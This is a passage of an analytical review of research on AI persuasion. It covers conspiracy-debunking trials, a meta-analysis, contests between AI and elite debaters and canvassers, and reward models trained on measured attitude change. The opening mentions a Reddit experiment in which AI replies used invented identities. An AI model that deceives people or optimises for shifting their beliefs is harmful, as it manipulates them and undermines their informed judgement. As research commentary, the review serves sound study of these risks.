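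The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash. Their summary does not separate the replies that used an invented identity from the rest, so readers cannot tell how much of the success came from argument. Linch still gives the result some weight, arguing that people who use AI to manipulate others will use unfair methods too. The result is a reasonable guide to what a dishonest operator could do with 2024 models, but it is little evidence of whether AI argues better than a human who is equally willing to lie.

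### Conspiracy beliefs, without a human persuader

One of the largest changes in belief in this period came from an experiment with no human persuader. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory, an unusually hard group to persuade.

Each participant described a theory they believed and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo or have an unrelated conversation. GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory for three rounds, using evidence tailored to what the person had written. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again. The control group matters because the researchers kept only people who believed their theory, and people chosen for high first ratings tend to give lower ones the second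 time.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%, so someone who began at 80 would on average end near 64. The researchers contacted participants in the first of their two experiments again after ten days and after two months, and the effect was still present at two months. The effect appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell. Dollman (2025) notes in *Debunkbot Analysis* that researchers who tried to correct false beliefs previously had to rely mostly on static material, which cannot respond to a person's own reasons for believing something.

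#### What the correction changed

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern, a warning to readers while a journal investigates, to the article because of errors in the published analysis. Phelan describes two problems in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The analysis code applied the screening criteria, the rules for who counted as a valid participant, differently than the article described. The public dataset also contained extra rows that a mistake in merging code had added. These problems made it hard for others to reproduce some of the article's numbers.

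Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited corrected data on 29 September 2026. The fall in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months. The original article reported on 2,190 believers. The corrected screening leaves 2,094, with 748 in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of the total, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after. The authors now analyse one secondary outcome, whether people intended to join protests, in only one wave of the second experiment.

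The error removed under 5% of participants and left the main effect unchanged, so it is not a reason to discard the finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

#### What a human arm would have added

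The experiment compared GPT-4 Turbo's effect on people's beliefs with that of an unrelated chat, so it cannot show whether a human would have persuaded them less. Linch treats it as evidence of strong AI persuasion because the effect was much larger than in earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy belief. But those attempts differed in format as well as in persuader, so a patient human with the same facts available, answering the same person for three rounds, might have done as well.

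Follow-up experiments are relevant to the comparison but don't settle it. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* used a preregistered experiment with 955 people to test whether the effect depends on knowing that the messenger is an AI. Belief also fell when participants thought the AI was a person. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. An experiment published by the ADL, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to counter antisemitic conspiracy theories and again had no human persuader.

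These results suggest that the replies persuade mainly through their content, and that the label on them matters little. If so, a human could in principle deliver the same content, but would need detailed knowledge of whichever theory the participant raised, whether about the moon landings or vaccines, and would have to produce it within minutes. GPT-4 Turbo's advantage here may be mostly breadth of knowledge. An experiment could test this by adding human persuaders with and without prepared notes on each theory.

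Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could also raise belief in conspiracy theories.

### What "no average difference" means

Hölbling and colleagues pooled studies that compared a language model directly with human persuaders. They searched five databases up to May 2025 and found 112 records, from which seven studies met their criteria, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The conspiracy experiment did not qualify because it had no human persuaders, and the Anthropic study and the Reddit test are not among the seven.

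| What the AI did | Model | Format | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy messages (Bai and colleagues) | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | One message | 1,608 |
| Messages in favour of vaccination | GPT-3 | One message | 1,245 |
| Propaganda | GPT-3 | One message | 4,116 |
| Stories about health | GPT-4 | One message | 734 |
| Political debates (Salvi and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Live conversation | 600 |
| Political persuasion by chatbot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Live conversation | 8,411 |
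| Quiz (Schoenegger and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Live conversation | 708 |

The outcomes differ as much as the tasks do. Some studies measured support for a policy, others counted quiz answers, and the vaccination study only asked people how effective they found the message. To put everything on one scale, Hölbling and colleagues computed Hedges' g for each comparison:

g = (mean outcome with AI − mean outcome with humans) / standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

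The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. A positive g means that the AI persuaded better. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 20, this is an AI lead of 0.4 points, with an interval from about 1 point behind humans to about 2 points ahead.

So the average is close to zero and fairly precise, but it can come from 12 ties, or from AI wins and human wins that cancel out. The statistic I² helps tell these apart by estimating the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between studies rather than from random sampling error. Here I² was 76%, so the results varied about four times as much as they would have if every study had been measuring the same true effect (1 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 4.2).

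If the 12 comparisons were about equally precise, a rough calculation from the confidence interval and I² implies that the true effect varies between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 0.11. A new study of the same general kind would then be expected to produce an effect between about −0.2 and +0.25. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, that range runs from humans ahead by 4 points to AI ahead by 5. The meta-analysis is therefore compatible with AI leading by 4.6 points in some set-ups, as it did against elite debaters in 2026, and with a clear human lead in others.

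When true effects differ between studies, the pooling method keeps large studies from dominating the average. On the same rough numbers, a comparison with 4,511 people counts only about twice as much as one with 300. The pooled figure is therefore closer to an average over research designs than over people, and it would change if researchers had run more live conversations and fewer one-off messages.

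#### Can the differences be explained?

Hölbling and colleagues looked for why results varied between studies. The model, format and topic each made no statistically significant difference on their own, but combined in one equation they accounted for 82% of the variation. In that equation, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.49 standard deviations lower in single messages than in live conversations, which would be a large gap.

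The equation has six coefficients and only 12 data points, and the authors warn that it may be overfitted, meaning that it fits quirks of these particular studies. Their table of studies shows that every GPT-3 comparison used single messages and every Claude comparison used live conversation, so only GPT-4 appears in both formats. But GPT-4's live conversations were about politics, and its single messages were about health. Any estimate of the effect of format therefore depends on that one contrast and on the assumption that the effects of topic and model simply add together. The equation also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

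The equation also predicts the quiz result badly. Adding up the coefficients for a live conversation with Claude on a topic outside politics and health gives 0.44 − 0.24 − 0.27 = −0.07, a slight human lead. Schoenegger and colleagues reported that Claude beat its paid human rivals by 7.6 points with a standard deviation of about 20, or roughly +0.38. Either the equation fits this study poorly, or the study's result entered the analysis in some other form. Either way, the equation is a poor basis for predicting which set-ups favour AI.

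The pooled estimate rose from slightly below zero in the earliest studies to slightly above zero later. This could reflect better models or, equally, the shift from single messages to live conversation over the same years, and the seven studies can't separate the two. Five of the 12 comparisons tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. "No average difference" fairly summarizes these mixed experiments on models that are now well out of date, but it isn't evidence that AI persuasion stops at the human level.

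## Does AI now out-persuade experts, and where does its advantage come from?

Most studies up to 2025 compared models that are now old with people who had little reason to try hard. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments that compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. They recorded 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 persuadees. They paid some of the human persuaders well, gave them weeks to prepare and let the best of them choose the topics. The AI persuaders were six commercial models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was a person or a machine.

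The first three experiments measured attitude change on ten British policy questions, such as whether to raise the state pension age or keep the monarchy. In the fourth, the people being persuaded were asked for money.

### The human opponents

The baseline group was 132 ordinary Prolific workers. To find better persuaders, the researchers first ran a four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 workers tried to persuade 2,634 others over 9,475 conversations. The workers with the largest estimated effects advanced each time, and roughly the top tenth were invited to the main experiment. The tournament therefore selected humans, instead of models, on measured attitude change. This appears to have helped, since the tournament's winners moved persuadees 7.2 points against 4.7 for random workers, though better pay and three hours of practice probably account for some of the difference.

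The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions they expected to argue best, and everyone else argued those positions too. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead in points (95% confidence interval) |
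|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 an hour, prizes, about £8 a conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour, prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour, prizes, about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
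| Coached debaters (43 of the 56) | £30 an hour, prizes, about £10 a conversation | 16 hours' paid preparation and 7 hours' practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The four best persuaders in a group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Payments per conversation also rose with a persuader's effect relative to the AI's, so the debaters and tournament winners had a financial reason to beat it.

AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. The highest estimated effect among the 318 individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average of 13.9. These individual estimates are statistically adjusted towards the group's average, because a debater had only about 20 conversations, too few to measure one person precisely. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 were significantly ahead of the AI, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance alone would have produced if they had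 all been exactly as good as it.

Human persuaders within each group also differed very little. The researchers estimated the standard deviation between them at about 0.7 points after removing noise. AI's lead over the debaters is more than six times that, so a somewhat better debater would not have closed the gap. Humans may be similar in persuasive ability, as the evolutionary argument would suggest, or 15 minutes of typing may give a gifted persuader little chance to show their skill.

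### Real money, in small amounts

The fourth experiment asked for donations because people can change a rating without giving anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. A control group had a neutral chat. Each person then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity.

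People who had talked to Claude gave 17.2p more than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4p more. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 10.8p (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with canvassers, and donors gave more on average. The researchers call Claude nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the 10.8p difference, because the canvassers' own effect could be anything from 0 to 12.8p.

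Linch thinks the experiment substantially overstates its result, because the donations were fractions of a pound and may tell us little about real giving. The firm's own figures support this criticism, since its donors had given an average of about £36 of their own money, while the people being persuaded in the experiment could give at most £1, which the researchers had just handed them. The experiment does show that AI's advantage extends to decisions that cost people money, but not that Claude would raise more than a street canvasser.

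Linch objects more broadly that the set-up is contrived, and that AI seems to have had much less influence in the world than one would expect from a better-than-professional persuader. Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the median human and the median professional. But Linch is rating a much broader ability, which includes building relationships, mass persuasion and inventing ideologies, so the guess and the experiment can both be right.

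Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of this. They paid the people being persuaded to pay attention, and people who would not volunteer for such conversations may respond differently. Persuader and persuadee were strangers, whereas much persuasion happens between people who know each other. The format also took away things human persuaders normally rely on, such as the face-to-face contact canvassers usually have. The chat software blocked pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so they could not prepare answers in advance. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* reports the psychologist Tom Stafford's comment that 14 minutes of sincere engagement is probably more than most of us give to opposing views in daily life.

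A comparison with what campaigns use has the same difficulty. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed some Americans a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and had others discuss the question with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. However, the median chatbot conversation ran to seven turns and 614 words from the AI, which is much more persuasion than fits into a minute of video. Campaigns can buy a minute of video time, but they may not be able to get voters to stay for a seven-turn conversation.

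These objections limit how far the result generalizes, but they give no reason to doubt it in the format tested. The humans there had more money, time and choice than in any earlier comparison, and they lost to every AI they faced that ran at full speed.

### Coaching the debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know whether persuaders would improve after encountering an AI that could beat them, as board game players had. They brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They could also see how far each of those conversations had moved the persuadee, which no human persuader in the study had been told before. Tournament entrants had learned only whether they had advanced to the next round.

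The debaters acted on the hint about information. Their messages grew by about 10 words (19%), and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (a 54% increase). Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

The debaters had in effect trained on measured attitude change for eight hours, and they improved little. This is weak evidence about how much a model could gain from the same signal, because each debater had about 20 scored conversations to learn from. The scores were so noisy that a debater who changed style based on 20 of them would mostly have been responding to chance. A model can learn from tens of thousands of conversations.

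### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent its 294 words almost at once. The second experiment therefore included a version of the AI held to human throughput, which is the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time. Software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because models that are told to write 51 words often write more, or fewer. The researchers solved this by resetting the instruction every day with the formula

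target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of the sample already collected and M is the model's average length so far. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its overall average back to 51 by the end.

The limits on message length and speed reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), leaving it level with the coached debaters. Because software randomly assigned persuadees to the two versions, this is good evidence that throughput caused most or all of the AI's lead over the debaters. The separate effects of length and speed are unknown because both were limited together, and no version of the AI wrote long messages slowly or short ones quickly.

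### The claim-density account

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets the AI present more information. They measure this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, as counted by a program. The unlimited AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the limited one about 12.

Two kinds of evidence support the idea. First, persuadees rated their partner after each conversation, and the limits lowered the ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell only about half as much, and the limited AI seemed more human. Second, in a linear fit across groups of persuaders, the logarithm of a group's average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The fit was about as good among the human groups alone and among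 the AI versions alone.

The earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had found a similar pattern. Across models instructed to use different strategies, each additional claim was associated with an estimated 0.30 more points of attitude change (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. The average correlation between density and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of the link was very uncertain.

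AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This fits the idea that AI's advantage comes from supplying facts, since people who already know the facts have less to gain from hearing them.

None of this shows that the claims themselves caused the persuasion, because the researchers didn't randomise the number of claims. They randomised the persuader, its instructions or its speed, each of which changes many things at once. The R² of 0.89 also rests on a handful of averages, with only four points from the human groups in the first two experiments. The groups that made more claims probably also had more training, better pay and more practice, and almost anything that improved along with preparation would fit those four points about as well. Within a single conversation, the causation can also be reversed, since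 someone who finds the discussion interesting stays longer and so hears more claims.

The tie between the coached debaters and the AI limited to 12 claims is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, as in the researchers' plot, then 4.2 / ln(37/12) gives about 3.7 points for each unit of the logarithm. Judging by the size of their improvement, the coached debaters made only 4 or 5 claims per conversation, so the limited AI should have beaten them by about 3.6 points. It didn't, and the confidence interval rules out a lead of more than 1.6. The debaters must have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by answering what the persuadee had actually said.

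A regression in the same study also gives weak evidence for this. After adjusting for the number of claims, humans were 1.4 points ahead of AI when the limited AI was included, though the interval just included zero. Without the limited AI, they were 0.9 points behind.

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct challenge. They gave newer models exactly the instruction to argue from information that had worked best in the 2025 study, and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade:

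| Model | Effect with plain instruction (percentage points) | Effect with information instruction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The effects are changes in the share of people who took the chatbot's side. The gains for Claude and Grok are small relative to the margins of error. The loss for GPT-5 is large, and GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop, from 17.1 to 12.7, in the previous experiment. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Using named sources, evidence and numbers had essentially no relationship with attitude change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest relationship. They warn that these too are correlations. A chatbot may suggest a petition because the person has already been persuaded.

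The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because rating how prominent evidence is in a conversation differs from counting claims. Also, a chatbot that writes 600 or 700 words probably makes many claims whatever its instructions, so if persuasion rises logarithmically with the number of claims, a few more would add little. Claim density seems to explain well why a fast AI out-persuades a slow typist, but the general rule that more claims mean more persuasion fails for at least one leading family of models.

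Even if the claims do cause attitude change, they could do it in several ways. They may inform people, who then update their views. They may signal expertise, impressing people who can't judge the facts but notice how many there are. Or they may come too fast for people to think of replies. The ratings can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because people who were informed, impressed or overwhelmed might all report strong arguments and a lot learned. An experiment could separate them by varying the number of claims, their quality, and how long people have to answer. Rewarding a model for attitude change would reinforce whichever of the three works, and only the first leaves people better informed.

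### Passing experts without a persuasion verifier

Hackenburg and colleagues only prompted their models, so AI out-persuaded debaters and canvassers in this format without anyone building a verifier for persuasion and training these models against it. This suggests that the lack of a verifier is not enough to hold AI at the human level.

One qualification is that the AI's instructions were themselves chosen by measuring attitude change. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had tested eight strategies on large numbers of people, and telling the model to lead with information beat a plain request to be persuasive by 2.3 points. Picking the winner of such a test is a crude, one-step way of optimising for the score. It can't explain the AI's whole lead, because even if it added the full 2.3 points, the AI would still have beaten the elite debaters by about 2.3 points and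 the canvassers by about 3.6. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that with some newer models, the plain request might even have done better.

The other concerns training that nobody outside the companies can see. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and thought to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, apparently because of OpenAI's later post-training. Developers commonly post-train models on human preferences, and raters may well prefer answers that convince them, so commercial models may have had a good deal of indirect training in sounding convincing. Rater preference is a looser signal than measured attitude change, and the raters' limits still apply to it. Still, "prompted, not trained" describes what the researchers did more accurately than it describes the models.

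None of this refutes the argument that a model trained by imitation stays about as persuasive as the people it imitates. A model could write sentences no more persuasive than a debater's and still win by sending five times as many. Whether the model won this way depends on how the tie is interpreted.

### Should speed count as skill?

The tie is no evidence that AI persuades better than an expert word for word. It is some evidence that AI persuades no better, but the limited AI was at a disadvantage. Its instructions were the ones that had worked best when messages could be any length, and leading with information may be a poor strategy in 50 words. Nobody had tuned it for short messages, while the debaters had done 16 hours of paid preparation and picked the topics. However, the limited AI's conversations ran longer, at about 6.4 turns against 4.7, so it may have written slightly more in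 total, about 330 words to the debaters' 290.

Other comparisons in which speed gives no advantage have also come out about even. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* found, in an experiment with 4,955 people, that written messages from GPT-4 were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. *This House Debates AI* entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 formal debates of six turns each against 20 experienced debaters. Llama won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth of 21. Independent raters decided the debates, so the result reflects judged quality, not attitude change. Both models are much older than the ones Hackenburg and colleagues used. Together, the results suggest that AI was roughly level with experts per message then and still was in 2026, but the tasks differ too much to treat this as a trend.

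People disagree about whether AI and human persuaders should be compared at equal speed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the limits on speed and length "artificial constraints". This seems right if the question is how much an AI can change someone's opinions. We judge chess programs better than human players without slowing them to human speed. Training on attitude change would reward gains from speed and cleverness equally, so it would favor whichever was easier to achieve.

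In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes roughly the opposite view of the 2025 experiments. He argues that the models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that their novelty is doing this at scale, not superhuman skill. That also seems right, but it answers a different question. Someone who fears an argument nobody can resist should care about persuasion per word, and on that measure the evidence shows AI reaching the level of a well-coached debater but not exceeding it.

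Training could add only so much to AI's advantage from speed, because people need time to read. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 294-word message takes about 70 seconds to read. Six of them take 7 minutes, which is half of the median conversation. When reading already takes up half the time, an AI can't gain much by writing faster. It would gain less in speech, since the same message takes anyone about two minutes to say aloud. Any large further gain would therefore have to come from longer conversations or from more attitude change per word, and prompting alone has so far produced only a tie on attitude change per word.

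## Has training on measured attitude change made AI more persuasive?

Training on measured attitude change has made AI more persuasive, but only by a few points so far, and mostly in models that were already weak persuaders. The best evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which did on a small scale what Barnes had proposed in 2021. The study collected attitude ratings before and after tens of thousands of conversations, trained a model on them, and tested in new conversations whether this made AI more persuasive.

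### How the researchers trained on the ratings

The project consisted of three studies between December 2024 and May 2025. In the first, people in the UK talked with one of 13 language models or joined a control group, and their conversations became the training data. The second and third studies tested persuaders that used those data. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Science*, reports a total of 76,977 participants, which counts some people more than once. Based on their Prolific accounts, 42,357 different people took part.

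The researchers built and used their reward model in four steps:

1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first study, with the ratings people gave before and after. People began only 49,075 persuasive conversations in that study, so the set seems to include neutral chats from the control group.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on), so a seven-turn conversation gave seven training examples.
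3. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. To stop it memorising quirks of the data, they also had it predict the persuadee's next message, whether the persuadee would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation.
4. In the later studies, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (second study) or 20 (third study) to each message from the persuadee. The reward model scored them all, and software sent the one with the highest score.

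People give their second rating only at the end of the conversation, so nobody knows which reply moved them. The second step deals with this problem, which a proof checker doesn't have. The reward model can compare many conversations that began differently and learn which early replies tend to come before a large change.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which needs no reward model. They discarded conversations with the weakest persuaders, then predicted each remaining person's second rating from their first rating, the issue and their personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the actual rating exceeded the prediction by the most, 9,270 in all. They then trained two open models from Meta to imitate these conversations. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion adjustable weights and is small enough for a laptop, and Llama 3.1 405B is about fifty times larger.

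### What the training added

The table shows each persuader's effect relative to the control group, with and without the reward model. Each persuader's own weights are the same in both columns.

| Persuader | Candidates per turn | Effect without reward model (points) | Effect with reward model (points) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
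| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The reward model added 2.32 points across the two Llama models (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75) and 0.63 points across the commercial models (0.21 to 1.05). The commercial models showed no gain in the second study and a gain of 0.80 points in the third. The overall gains were almost the same, at 2.22 and 0.56 points, when the researchers counted everyone who quit before the second rating as not having changed their attitude. Differences between the gains of individual commercial models could easily be due to chance.

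The published abstract reports a more impressive increase in persuasiveness from post-training, of as much as 51%. This matches the top row of the table, where the weakest persuader went from 5.93 to 8.97. The figure accurately describes the largest gain but is a poor guide to what the method does for a model that already persuades well.

Llama 8B was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a reward model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, chose each of its replies. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg describes this as evidence that small, widely available models can match massive proprietary ones after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning Llama 8B itself raised its effect only from 5.93 to 6.72 points. The result shows that a small model can match a large one when paired with a large reward model.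 Running the pair on a laptop would require a smaller reward model.

The reward model seems to have done more than favour replies with more facts. It raised the number of fact-checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation in the Llama models. At the researchers' estimate of 0.30 points per claim, this would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest may have come from better claims, better answers to what the person being persuaded had said, or longer replies. The selected replies were also slightly less accurate.

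### Why copying successful conversations failed

Fine-tuning on the 9,270 successful conversations added 0.26 points across the two Llama models, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.69. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, fine-tuning on comments that had earned deltas did not help either.

One likely reason is that the researchers' filter found persuadable people more often than good arguments. The study's margins of error imply that second ratings scattered by about 16 points around the predicted value, a little less than the 20 points assumed earlier for sample sizes. If differences in how well the AI argued had a standard deviation of 2 points, they would account for 2²/16², or 1/64, of the variance in outcomes. The top quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen conversations would beat the prediction by about 20 points. Only 1/64 of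 that excess would reflect better arguments, so a model that copied the conversations perfectly would gain about 0.3 points.

The 2 points are a guess, so the close match with the measured 0.26 is partly luck. But even 4 points would give a gain of only 1.3.

The reward model learned from the same noisy ratings, but it fitted averages over all 56,283 conversations, so much of the noise canceled out and it didn't need to classify individual conversations as good or bad. Its training data also included failures. A model trained only on successes can't learn which of their features also appear in failures. This supports the distinction between imitation and training on a score, although the evidence comes from a single study.

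### The arithmetic of choosing the best reply

The gain from best-of-k selection depends on three quantities: the number of candidate replies (k), the standard deviation of their true effects on the persuadee in points (s), and the correlation between the reward model's scores and those true effects (r). An r of 0 means the scores predict the effects no better than chance, and an r of 1 means they predict them perfectly. If scores and effects follow a bell curve, a reply that scores z standard deviations above average has a true effect about r × s × z points above average.

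The highest of 12 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 20 lies 1.87 above it. So:

- with 12 candidates, gain per turn ≈ r × s × 1.63
- with 20 candidates, gain per turn ≈ r × s × 1.87

With r = 0.3 and s = 1 point, for example, choosing from 12 candidates adds about half a point per turn.

We can estimate r × s from the measured gains. Conversations averaged seven turns. If the gains from each turn simply add up, the 2.32 points for the Llama models come to 0.33 per turn, which makes r × s about 0.20. The 0.80 points for the commercial models in the third study come to 0.11 per turn, which makes r × s about 0.06. The gains probably don't add up fully, since a persuadee who has just heard the best argument will be moved less by the next one. But the ratio between the two groups should be roughly right, with r × s less than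 a third as large for the commercial models.

Generating more candidates helps very little. The average highest draw rises to 2.51 standard deviations with 100 candidates and 3.24 with 1,000, so writing 83 times as many replies as the second study did would only double the gain.

#### Why consistent models leave less to select

The researchers suggest that s is smaller for commercial models because their developers' post-training makes their replies more consistent. If all 12 candidates open with the same statistic and close with the same question, choosing the best one gains little, even with a perfect reward model.

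A lower r could produce the same result. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained mostly on conversations with GPT-4o and weaker models, so it may have been bad at judging which replies from an equally capable model were more persuasive. The measured gains give only the product of r and s, so they can't separate the two explanations.

The method also restricted s because all the candidates for a given reply came from the same instruction, such as to tell stories or to lead with information. The best and worst of the eight instructions differed by almost 4 points, so drawing candidates from several of them would give the reward model more to choose from. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* therefore treats its result as a lower bound on what reward models can add. This seems right for selection, though part of the gain would come from finding the best instruction,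 which doesn't need a reward model.

### A larger gain from OpenAI's own post-training

The reward model's gains are small compared with the 3.50-point gap (95% confidence interval 2.91 to 4.09) between the two versions of GPT-4o, which apparently differ only in OpenAI's post-training. That gap is more than five times what the reward model added to commercial models, and more than twice what the researchers expected from a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gain came from training on people's reactions, from the model making more claims, or from something else. The gap shows that the commercial models still had room to improve when the reward model was adding less than a point.

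Best-of-k selection could not have achieved all of that possible improvement. The chance of sending any particular reply is at most k times the chance that the model would write it in a single attempt. If a model would write a very persuasive reply once in 10,000 attempts, choosing from 12 candidates sends it at most 12 times in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If each round of training doubled the chance of that reply, ten rounds would raise it from one in 10,000 to about one in ten.

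To estimate the combined effect, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose mix of persuader, instruction, training and personalization was predicted to work best. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. We cannot tell how much of the difference came from training on attitude scores, but the table suggests it was a small part. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, newer models with no reward model averaged 13.9 points, although on different issues.

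### Reinforcement learning on live ratings

The work described so far used only selection. The reward model learned from human ratings, but its scores were never used to update the persuader's weights. The researchers could have used the reward model for reinforcement learning, training the persuader against it over millions of attempts.

Nobody appears to have published a run in which a persuader learned by reinforcement from the attitude changes of live people. Published runs use simulated persuadees instead. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model learned to persuade a larger one. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the reward is the change in the simulated persuadee's beliefs, as measured from inside the model. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*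 (2026) rewards a program for choosing strategies that lead to agreement and donations, and penalises it when persuadees change their minds afterwards. AI companies may have run private experiments on live users without any public record.

The claim that reinforcement learning on measured attitude change could take AI well past human persuaders remains untested. The existing results come from an early stage, in which researchers have built a noisy verifier and used it in the most cautious way.

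#### What the data cost

Conversations averaged nine minutes, so the 56,283 in the training set took about 8,400 hours of participants' time. At £12 an hour, the rate the researchers paid in their 2026 experiments, they would cost about £100,000, not counting surveys and screening. This is little money for a political campaign, let alone an AI company. The researchers would have paid for about half of the conversations anyway, to compare models. They ran the other half, all with GPT-4o, to collect training data.

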